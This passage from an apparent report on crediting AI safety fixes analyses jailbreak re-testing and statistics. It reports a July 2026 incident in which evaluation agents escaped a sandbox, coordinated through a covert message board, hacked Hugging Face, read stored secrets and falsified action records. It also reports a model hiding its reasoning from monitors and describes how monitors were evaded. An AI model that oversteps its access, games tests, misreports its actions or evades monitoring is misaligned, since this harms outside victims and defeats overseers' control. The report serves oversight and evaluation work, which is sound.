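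The release may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI had other safeguards, such as banning suspicious accounts and reserving some advanced hacking help for verified users. A safety case that relied on those safeguards would have to credit them separately.

### Repeated rounds on GPT-5.6

AISI tested the next model over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and trying again after OpenAI improved the system. OpenAI also gave its testers an unusual amount of help. They could read the exact wording of its policies and the monitor's reasoning, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this, so a criminal would probably need more time than AISI did.

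AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, and some let it carry out long tasks such as developing an attack on a software flaw. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

After several rounds, AISI's results are evidence about the process that produces fixes as well as about each fix. OpenAI does not give the number of rounds, but suppose AISI had tested three updates and got past all of them. Someone who began with no opinion about OpenAI's updates could use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, to estimate the chance that the next one would keep AISI out:

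(0 successes + 1) / (3 attempts + 2) = 1/5

If an update counts as working only when it stops the institute from finding a jailbreak, the credit formula would limit the next update to a risk reduction factor of 1.25. That is too harsh if each update made the next jailbreak harder to find. An update that raises the time needed from two hours to twenty is worth having, yet this calculation would count it as a failure. The hours of expert effort in each round would show whether jailbreaks became harder to find, but OpenAI said only that they often took hours.

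OpenAI reports better results from its own testing. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, a measure of computing time, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% under that jailbreak. OpenAI then added more mitigations, which reduced the success rate to 0%.

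This fix clearly worked against the attack that prompted it. The risk reduction that the 0% result supports depends on how many tasks were in the test. With no successes in 100 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), so the test would support a reduction factor of only about 3. With 1,000 tasks, it would support a factor of about 33. Either factor would apply only to that attack, and AISI's testers were finding others before the same launch, so the drop from 10% to 0% does not measure the reduction in hacking misuse in general.

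Four private red-teaming companies also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI reports that before release it mitigated everything they found. OpenAI says only that it "worked to" mitigate AISI's jailbreaks. The difference may be only in the wording, but a safety case needs to state which jailbreaks the final system blocks and who confirmed it.

On sets of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk hacking content, so the share it missed was nearly four times as large for hacking. A developer therefore can't use a good re-test in one subject to justify credit for a fix in the other, even when both rely on the same kind of monitor.

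### Forty times the effort

The best evidence that safeguards can improve comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compared tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In each, an expert found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer requests for help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

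AISI credits improvements like this to several developments, including extra layers of monitoring, better safety training and more work on finding and quickly repairing universal jailbreaks. Repairs are therefore only part of the explanation, and the comparison can't show how much any one repair contributed. The comparison also covers just two systems, tested on the subject that developers defend most heavily. Elsewhere AISI found much less progress, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up.

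The expert needed only 10 minutes with the first system because a publicly known jailbreak still worked. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new one. Blocking known jailbreaks is the least ambitious kind of fix, but without it, an attacker needs only enough time to find a working jailbreak online.

Extra effort reduces risk only if it makes people give up, so a 40-fold increase in effort isn't a 40-fold reduction in risk. Many casual users would give up long before 7 hours, but a criminal group could spare an expert for a day. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own testers, which makes the improvement more valuable against novices. Expert time may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

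AISI notes that developers cannot patch jailbreaks in models whose weights anyone can download, because they no longer control the copies. A fix in the next version, however effective, can't count toward a safety case for the old one.

Developers also cannot expect a more capable model to be harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into its defences.

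### Retrained models and alignment tests

The failures described so far involve people misusing a model, but OpenAI has also had models misbehave without anyone asking them to. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Among other changes, it trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions.

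OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red teams. Six days later it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which tests its staff had built after training the model, and how one test related to the training and the July incident. Kutasov's experiments show why readers need this information. OpenAI also warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

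On 28 September AISI published a less favourable result from a new test. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks involve tampering with software or a service that the real target depends on.

Both sets of results can be right, because a model may be better at refusing harmful requests and also more willing to take harmful steps of its own towards a harmless goal. GPT-6 Astra may also have attacked more often partly because it was more capable, and could carry out attacks that earlier models would have abandoned. That would make the result weaker evidence against the training, but it would not lower the risk. The July incident began with agents acting on their own, so a safety case that cited the new training as a fix for it would have to give AISI's test more weight than the refusal tests.

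In September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deception and overstepping its task. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A safety case could present GPT-6.2 as the fix for those failings, but comparing it only with GPT-6.1 could overstate the improvement. If GPT-6.2 deceived people less than GPT-6.1 did, it might only have returned to the level of GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. The safety case's author should compare GPT-6.2 with both earlier models.

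Withholding a model that fails is a good policy, but it also makes a pass harder to interpret. Suppose that a deceptive model has a 20% chance of getting through a company's alignment tests. If the company develops three such models and releases the first one that passes, there is a 49% chance it will release one. Littlewood and Wright's warning about repeated tests of reactor software also applies to a series of models. Once a model passes, the company can guard against this by running a second set of tests that played no part in choosing it.

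## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice had to decide how much to trust repairs to its research systems. In early July it restarted its hacking evaluations two days after discovering that AI agents had taken over an internal service. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and some then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced a much larger set of repairs and took longer to rely on them.

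The evaluation behind the incident, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. It installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that had internet access. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do.

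### From the first warnings to the restart

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

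Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that someone had taken over the service with administrator powers. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed a shared credential from new research work, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests agents could make. They also set up a fresh copy of the service, which incidentally erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet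 through a separate flaw nobody at OpenAI had known about.

OpenAI gives two dates for the rebuild. In its blog post, OpenAI lists it under 8 July, the day agents regained internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI says the rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The earlier date is more likely, since the evaluations that used the rebuilt service resumed on 7 July. If so, the fix seemed to hold for 47 hours, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But the hacking evaluations were paused for most of those 47 hours, so the lack of a breach in that time was only weak evidence that the fix worked.

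### How much credit the restart implied

OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the risk it accepted on 7 July, but we can make a rough one from the earlier failures. In the 54 days between the first note and the discovery on 5 July, agents breached containment in two serious ways, by reaching the internet and by becoming administrators. That is about one serious failure every 27 days. If such failures happen at random, a week of further evaluations had about a 23% chance of another, assuming the fix had no effect. A risk reduction factor of 2 would cut this to 12%, and a factor of 10 to 2.6%. OpenAI needed either a very effective fix or a high tolerance for another escape to restart with the same model, the same evaluation and a service that could still reach the internet.

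The fix seems to have worked on the flaw it was built for. On 9 July agents tried to become administrators again and failed, but on 13 July others succeeded through a different flaw. In the credit formula, p and e may both have been close to 1 for the original route, while s, the share of the risk that ran through it, was small.

Some of the risk also came from the model. The research model had trained while the first message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs that produced it, agents increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the agents' messages but did not change these tendencies. By the evening of 8 July, agents had a new message board on the rebuilt service.

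Some people at OpenAI knew much of this before the restart. The team working in late May had seen forbidden internet access, and the 27 June responders had described the message board. Yet OpenAI says that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. They were judging a fix to one compromised service without knowing that agents had been cooperating through it for weeks.

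OpenAI may have had a further warning. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents spent about two months using a nearly abandoned programming site to swap tips on cheating in tests. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to find a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the independent researchers who discovered the episode inferred that staff had found out and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the episode but did not say when it learned of it. If the researchers are right, OpenAI had evidence before 7 July that agents will look for another message board when they lose one.

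In OpenAI's defence, its security team found the compromise, closed the known route and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker within about a day. That would be a good response to many ordinary break-ins, and most companies restore a service once they have patched it. But OpenAI was restoring the service to the intruder, and was about to launch tens of thousands of agents whose task was to find ways of exploiting software.

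### Tests that might have exposed the gap

If OpenAI had replayed the June attack, it would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the fix worked, because that route was closed. The three failed attempts on 6 July were in effect an accidental test of internet access, and their failure supported the same wrong conclusion.

A variant test would have had a better chance. In both May and July, agents reached the internet by getting Artifactory to make requests for them, though they used different flaws. Testers who had asked whether the service could still be made to contact an unapproved address, by any method, would have been testing for the kind of failure that happened in July. To do that, they would have needed to know about the access in May.

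The most informative test would have been to run the same agents against a sealed copy of the rebuilt service and tell them to reach a dummy server that stood in for the internet. Agents found the real route within about a day of evaluations resuming, so a one-day test on the same scale would probably have found it too. A test with a few dozen agents could easily have missed it. Passing the test also would not have ruled out the other flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited by 13 July.

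OpenAI could also have tested its alarms in a few minutes by having an employee send a forbidden request through Artifactory. Agents had unauthorised internet access for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the incident, but doesn't explain how. A safety case with such a phrase needs to describe the test, because checking that a sandbox blocks ordinary connections is very different from asking a capable model to escape.

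### The breach and the second alert

Once online, agents looked for anything that might help them with ExploitGym. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents suspected that Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets, held useful clues. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

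Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about strange activity in its own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. The next day, investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face.

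### What evidence supported the August measures

OpenAI immediately blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and shut down the research model. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that it had encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Removing a service deserves more credit than patching it, because an engineer can check that the service is gone without predicting every way to attack it.

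This credit covers only what OpenAI removed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the research model could not rule out the same behaviour in related models.

The August measures went further, but many were unfinished. In this table, "announced only" is the lowest step on the ladder of evidence.

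| Measure | State in late August | Best evidence then published |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Artifactory and the research model | Done in July | Direct inspection could confirm it |
| Stricter sandboxes and network limits | Partly in place | Red-teaming during the pause, without detailed results |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Running and expanding | Replay of the July incident |
| Product instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions | In use in products | Preliminary experiments and a replay |
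| More alignment training | Under way | Announced only |
| Continuous automated attacks on the sandboxes | In development | Announced only |
| Tools for halting evaluations quickly | In development | Announced only |
| Clearer rules for escalating alerts | Partly in force | Announced only |

Test results for GPT-6 Astra in September gave mixed evidence about the alignment training. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a poor baseline for this incident because Sol powered only about 5% of the agents involved. A safety case that presents the new training as a fix for the July incident should compare Astra with the research model. OpenAI has locked that model away, but the comparison could perhaps use the records of its July runs.

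### Whether monitoring would have caught the breach

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI uses other models to read this reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It already monitored much of its training and internal coding this way, but not the July evaluations. OpenAI claims that the system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face.

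The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some called it unauthorised or unethical. The main gap was that nobody had switched on the monitors for these runs. Extending the monitors to all such evaluations is a real improvement and easy to confirm.

The replay test is limited evidence that monitoring will catch the next incident, because investigators already knew what had happened and which records to check. OpenAI also says that, for its review of past runs, it used what the investigation had found to make its monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. It does not say whether the deployed monitor includes those changes. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had used to improve it, and the result could overstate how well the monitor would handle other incidents. A fairer test would use the version that existed on 7 July,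 or try the current one on incidents that played no part in improving it.

OpenAI would also need to report false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every run would have caught the July agents too. If OpenAI ran 50,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one in a thousand, staff would get 50 false alarms a day. They might then start to dismiss alerts, as they dismissed the real one on 27 June.

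"More than a day" also covers a wide range. Agents had internet access for about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. About 44 hours before that breach, they had broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. An alert 25 hours before the 11 July breach would have been early enough for Hugging Face but too late for the Modal customer.

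An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. Responders let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, and took five and a half hours to begin stopping it on 19 July. Suppose the new monitor catches 95% of similar incidents, but staff stop only half of those in time. Together they would prevent 47.5% of such incidents, a risk reduction factor of 1.9. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts could raise this considerably. An unannounced night drill would test whether staff follow it.

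The result may not carry over to newer models either. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why the company had released a "less monitorable" model weeks after the incident. Blumenthal (2026) also cited signs that Astra hid its thinking when it knew it was being monitored. OpenAI would need to measure how much its monitor catches on Astra before crediting the monitor with reducing risk from that model. A success rate measured on the July agents, which wrote out more of their reasoning, could be far too high for Astra.

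### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often models attack infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in the technical report. It attributes the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup for Codex, its coding agent, in another. Both setups may work equally well, but a safety case has to name the one its author tested.

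The published figure also doesn't include the number of runs. If 5% of runs attacked infrastructure under research settings, a hundredfold drop would bring that to 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, OpenAI would need about 6,000 runs in the product setup with no attacks. The words "can drop" don't make clear whether a hundredfold drop was the typical result or the best one.

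Even if the factor of 100 were solid, it would not apply to future evaluations unless OpenAI changes how it runs them. The factor compares research runs with product runs, and OpenAI deliberately leaves out product safeguards when it measures its models' maximum capabilities. Using the product instructions in evaluations might also make agents less persistent, so OpenAI could underestimate their abilities.

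When many agents are running, a hundredfold drop per agent can reduce the chance of an incident by much less than a hundredfold. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. With the same reduction, about seven would still have been expected to join in, and the chance of at least one joining would have been 99.9%. A single agent found both the working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers. Seven agents would probably have done less damage than 700, since the group achieved things that its members could not have managed alone. But a safety case about containment has to consider the first agent to get out as well as the average one.

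### The pause and the gradual restart

OpenAI was more careful in August, when it paused some training and resumed work in stages. Even lower-risk hacking evaluations needed new approval, and OpenAI required network limits, monitoring and review for each workload before restarting it.

These measures deserve real credit, especially the gradual restart. In July, OpenAI went from a newly patched service to running tens of thousands of agents within days. If a control fails when only a few projects are running, the failure is likely to do less harm and staff may find it sooner. The gradual restart has this benefit even if the controls are weaker than OpenAI hopes.

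The red-teaming during the pause is the right kind of test, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how much credit it deserves. OpenAI has not said how long the red teams worked, whether they used agents as capable as those in July, or what they found.

The purpose of the measures is also less clear than their timing suggests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". They were also a response to Astra's hacking abilities. This may well have made them broader than a patch for one incident, but a safety case still has to show which of them would have stopped the July agents.

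### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the incident. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. They described the agents' behaviour in much more detail than OpenAI had, but their scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs. Their report therefore does not justify credit for any fix, and a safety case would be wrong to cite it as independent approval of the August measures.

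The incident helps in judging what a fix has to deal with. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, and that more than 90% of those active during the attack quickly joined in. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained falsified records of agents' actions, though all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both statements may be true if the monitors read different logs, but anyone crediting the monitors with reducing risk would need to check this.

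The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Because they had so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, for much of the analysis. They acknowledged that the model made errors and that they could not rule out that it deceived them deliberately.

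Critics questioned whether this was independent at all. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite similar concerns about trade secrets, according to the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*.

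Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI also invited them back twice when their data turned out to be incomplete, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their openness about the limits makes the findings more credible. The critics are still right about the arrangement, because a company that chooses the dates and questions can avoid scrutiny of its weakest fixes without withholding any documents.

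### A later test of the monitoring

In October, OpenAI's monitoring received the kind of test that the August claims lacked. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had discovered "a number of novel vulnerabilities".

A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found several new vulnerabilities, so skilled testers will probably find some in any system of this kind. A monitor with known gaps may still catch most agents, particularly those that make no effort to hide. But OpenAI's claim that monitoring would have given it more than a day's warning was based on agents that were not trying to evade the monitor. For agents that do try, the October test is better evidence, and any credit should wait until OpenAI has repaired the vulnerabilities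 and someone has attacked the system again.

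## What a re-test must show before a fix is credited

Suppose OpenAI repairs the gaps that the October testers found in its monitoring, and its engineers are 70% sure the repairs work. If new testers attack the monitor and fail, the engineers should become more confident. How much more depends on how likely the testers would have been to fail even if the repairs didn't work.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

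Let p be the confidence in a fix before testing, and m the chance that a failed fix would pass any one test anyway. If a working fix always passes, the confidence after n passes in a row is

p / (p + (1 − p)·mⁿ)

A failed fix that would pass half the tests has only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. Five passes therefore raise confidence that the fix works from 70% to about 99%. A test that replays the original failure is easier to pass, because the developer built the fix around that example. If a failed fix would pass such a test 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing five in a row, and five passes raise confidence only to about 80%.

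| Passes in a row | Failed fix passes 50% of tests | Failed fix passes 90% | Failed fix passes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 70% |

The credit formula would allow a risk reduction factor of up to about 76 after five passes on the harder tests, but only about 5 after five replays. Matching the five harder tests would take 33 replays, assuming each replay could reveal something new. If the fix has only memorised the example, more replays add no evidence.

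Good testers sometimes get past good fixes too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a failed attack is informative only if the attackers would have done better against a bad system than against a good one. With one set of Kaur's illustrative figures, testers would beat 90% of bad fixes and 10% of good ones, so a single failed attack raises confidence that the fix is good from 70% to 95%. If they would beat 85% of good fixes instead, confidence rises only to 78%. A team's high success rate elsewhere therefore doesn't prove that its failure to beat a fix is strong evidence that the fix works.

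Kaur recommends checking the testers with a positive control, a model already known to be capable of the harmful output. For a fix, the developer could prepare a weak patch that blocks the original jailbreak and little else, then give testers both versions without saying which is which. If they can't get past the weak patch, their failure to get past the real one is poor evidence that the fix works.

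### How many clean tests a claimed rate needs

A safety case often has to state a failure rate, and establishing one takes more tests. If a system fails with probability r on each of n independent tests, its chance of passing them all is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures.

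The risk reduction factor also depends on how often the attack worked before the fix.

| Attack's success rate before the fix | Clean tests to support a factor of 10 | Clean tests to support a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38 | 375 |
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A developer can check a patch against a reliable jailbreak in an afternoon, but checking a fix for something a model does once in a hundred tasks takes thousands of clean runs. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance would be only 0.5%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the rate is lower than that.

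These numbers assume that the tests are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose a developer writes 12 harmful requests and rewords each one 25 times. With a weak correlation of 0.1 between rewordings, Kaur's rough correction reduces the 300 prompts to the equivalent of about 88 independent ones, and the 1% limit rises to 3.4%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes an extreme case in which the first result determines all the others. A system that fails on 10% of demands would then have a 90% chance of passing all 300 tests, the same as its chance of passing one.

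### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Skilled attackers deliberately base each attempt on the last refusal, which breaks the independence assumption because their chance of success changes as they go. Kaur therefore counts a hundred requests from an expert, each based on the previous answer, as one trial. The same applies to automated attacks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using an algorithm to send one system thousands of questions until it complied. If the system had never complied, that would have counted as one unsuccessful campaign, not thousands of passed tests.

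Independent trials would have to be separate campaigns by people who share no notes. Five unsuccessful campaigns would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 45% of such campaigns succeed. Getting that figure below 10% would take 29 unsuccessful campaigns, which few developers could arrange after every patch.

Testers measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, usually in hours of skilled work. Requiring that they find none would be unrealistic, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 120 hours without one gives 95% confidence that finding one takes more than 40 hours on average. Real searches are less steady, so testers should also record what they tried and whether they still had promising ideas when they stopped.

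Money is another measure of an attacker's effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and the highest estimate was more than 100 times the lowest. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Yet AISI, which had unusual access to pre-launch versions, often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6. A cost estimate therefore applies only to attackers with skills and access similar to the testers'.

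Clymer and colleagues suggest black markets as another source of prices. Their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks there whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. If a working jailbreak costs $50, the 200 hours an expert needed to find it hardly matter.

The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead reports that one model took about five hours to break for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

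### Conditions for a good re-test

Testers have to attack the configuration that people will use. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports on hacking tests it ran with the models' safeguards switched off, and warns that the results don't reflect public deployment. Such tests are a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but they provide no evidence about a repaired safeguard. Testers also couldn't verify OpenAI's final GPT-5.5 updates because the test version was wrongly configured. The safety case should name the exact version tested, including any instructions and blocking thresholds, because changing a threshold can invalidate the result.

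Someone other than the fix's makers should choose the variants and keep them secret until the test. To choose well, that person needs to understand what caused the failure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and judge whether the planned countermeasures address the root causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the first variant test will often rely on a provisional diagnosis. If a variant gets past the fix and the developer trains on it, the next test needs a new set of variants.

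Independent testers can still depend on the goodwill of the company they test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could leave the project silently and remove non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on some removals. A simple protection for a re-test is to agree beforehand that the testers may publish the number of attempts and failures, whatever the result.

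The testers should also decide in advance when to stop, so that nobody can keep testing until the system passes. A system that fails 1% of the time will pass 300 tests in a row after about 1,900 tests on average, which an automated test can reach quickly. The plan should also cover what happens after a failure. If it allows one failure from the start, about 475 tests are enough to support a 1% limit on the failure rate.

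A fix that stops the jailbreak may make the system worse in other ways, and small changes are hard to detect. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a change from 0.5% to 1% requires about 3,700 prompts for each version. A developer would need that many to check whether a patch had doubled the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0.5%. Large side effects, like those in PatchBench, can be detected with far fewer prompts.

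If a model recognises a test and decides to behave well throughout, hundreds of clean results all come from that one decision and may provide almost no evidence that the fix works. A re-test should therefore measure this evaluation awareness before and after the fix.

Monitoring after release has to look for failures actively, just as medical researchers have to look for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to classify how common a side effect is. Jailbreak reports from users have the same weakness, because the people most interested in a jailbreak have the least reason to report it.

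A developer can correct for missed failures if it measures what share of them its monitor catches. Suppose 3,000 people independently try to get past a patch and the monitor flags no successes. The success rate is probably below 0.1% if the monitor would catch every success, but that limit rises to 1% if it would catch only one in ten. Staff can estimate the monitor's catch rate by planting known examples of successful attacks.

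### An illustrative credit schedule

The illustrative schedule below applies to a patch for a jailbreak that could contribute to severe harm. Each percentage is the largest share of the developer's claimed risk reduction that the safety case may count. No regulator or company uses this schedule, and another author could defend different numbers.

| Step on the ladder | Result required | Most credit | Highest possible factor | Credit lapses after |
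|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only | None | 0% | 1 | Not applicable |
| Replay test | The original jailbreak fails on 300 new requests | 20% | 1.25 | One week |
| Variant test | 60 unrelated variants written by outsiders all fail | 50% | 2 | One month |
| Fresh adversarial test | Five separate teams each fail after 40 hours | 90% | 10 | Three months |
| Operating record | Three months of monitored use, then another adversarial test | 100% | Whatever the tests support | Three months |

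The early limits are lower than an engineer would calculate by starting at 70% confidence, because the people who made the fix usually supply that figure. A developer with a dated log of similar fixes could use its own success rate instead. Credit lapses for the same reason that an untested safety valve loses credit over time. It should end immediately if the developer changes the model or the safeguard in a way that could affect the result.

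### One jailbreak from report to full credit

For example, the hypothetical developer from the start of this report had a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year after outsiders got past its classifier. Its limit was 2 in 10,000, and it claimed that an update would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000.

On the day of the report, the developer moves all unverified users to an older model that lacks the dangerous ability. It can't just block questions on the dangerous subject, because the classifier that recognises them is what failed. If unverified users account for 70% of the risk and few of them can get verified accounts, the move lowers the risk to 1.5 in 10,000. An engineer can confirm the change by logging in from an unverified account, but the 70% is still an estimate.

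| Day | What happens | Credit for the patch | Risk per 10,000 with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An outsider reports the jailbreak | None | 5.0 |
| 1 | The developer installs a patch | 0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | The patch passes a replay test | 20% | 4.2 |
| 6 | Three of 60 variants get through | 20% | 4.2 |
| 8 | A revised patch passes the replay test | 20% | 4.2 |
| 12 | The revised patch blocks 60 new variants | 50% | 3.0 |
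| 33 | Five teams fail to beat it | 90% | 1.4 |
| 123 | Monitoring and a second adversarial test reveal no failures | 100% | 1.0 |

During the adversarial test, the teams also attack a deliberately weak patch without knowing which version is which. Four of the five teams beat the weak patch within 40 hours, so their failure to beat the real one is some evidence that it works. On day 33 the developer restores everyone's access to the newer model. The real patch had been protecting verified users, to whatever extent it worked, since the first day.

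If one team had beaten the patch after 35 hours, the developer could put that time into Clymer's calculation to work out how many attackers would give up sooner. The result might still be good enough for release.

### Objections to strict rules

Strict rules need not slow down patching, because a developer can install a patch after a quick check that it doesn't make things worse, and credit it later. Daily updates are harder because they leave no time for a full test. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously while the system is in use. The developer could then credit its updating process based on those results, and run a quick automated check on each daily version to make sure old jailbreaks still fail.

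Strict rules could also discourage disclosure. A company that loses credit whenever it reports a failure has a reason not to look for one, and outside testers may lose access if their findings lose the company too much credit. A safety case regime can reduce this problem by treating reported flaws more leniently than hidden ones. A company that reports a flaw could keep operating under access limits, while one caught hiding a flaw would also lose credit for related safeguards. This works only if someone else is likely to find the hidden flaw. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Such testing would make flaws harder to hide.

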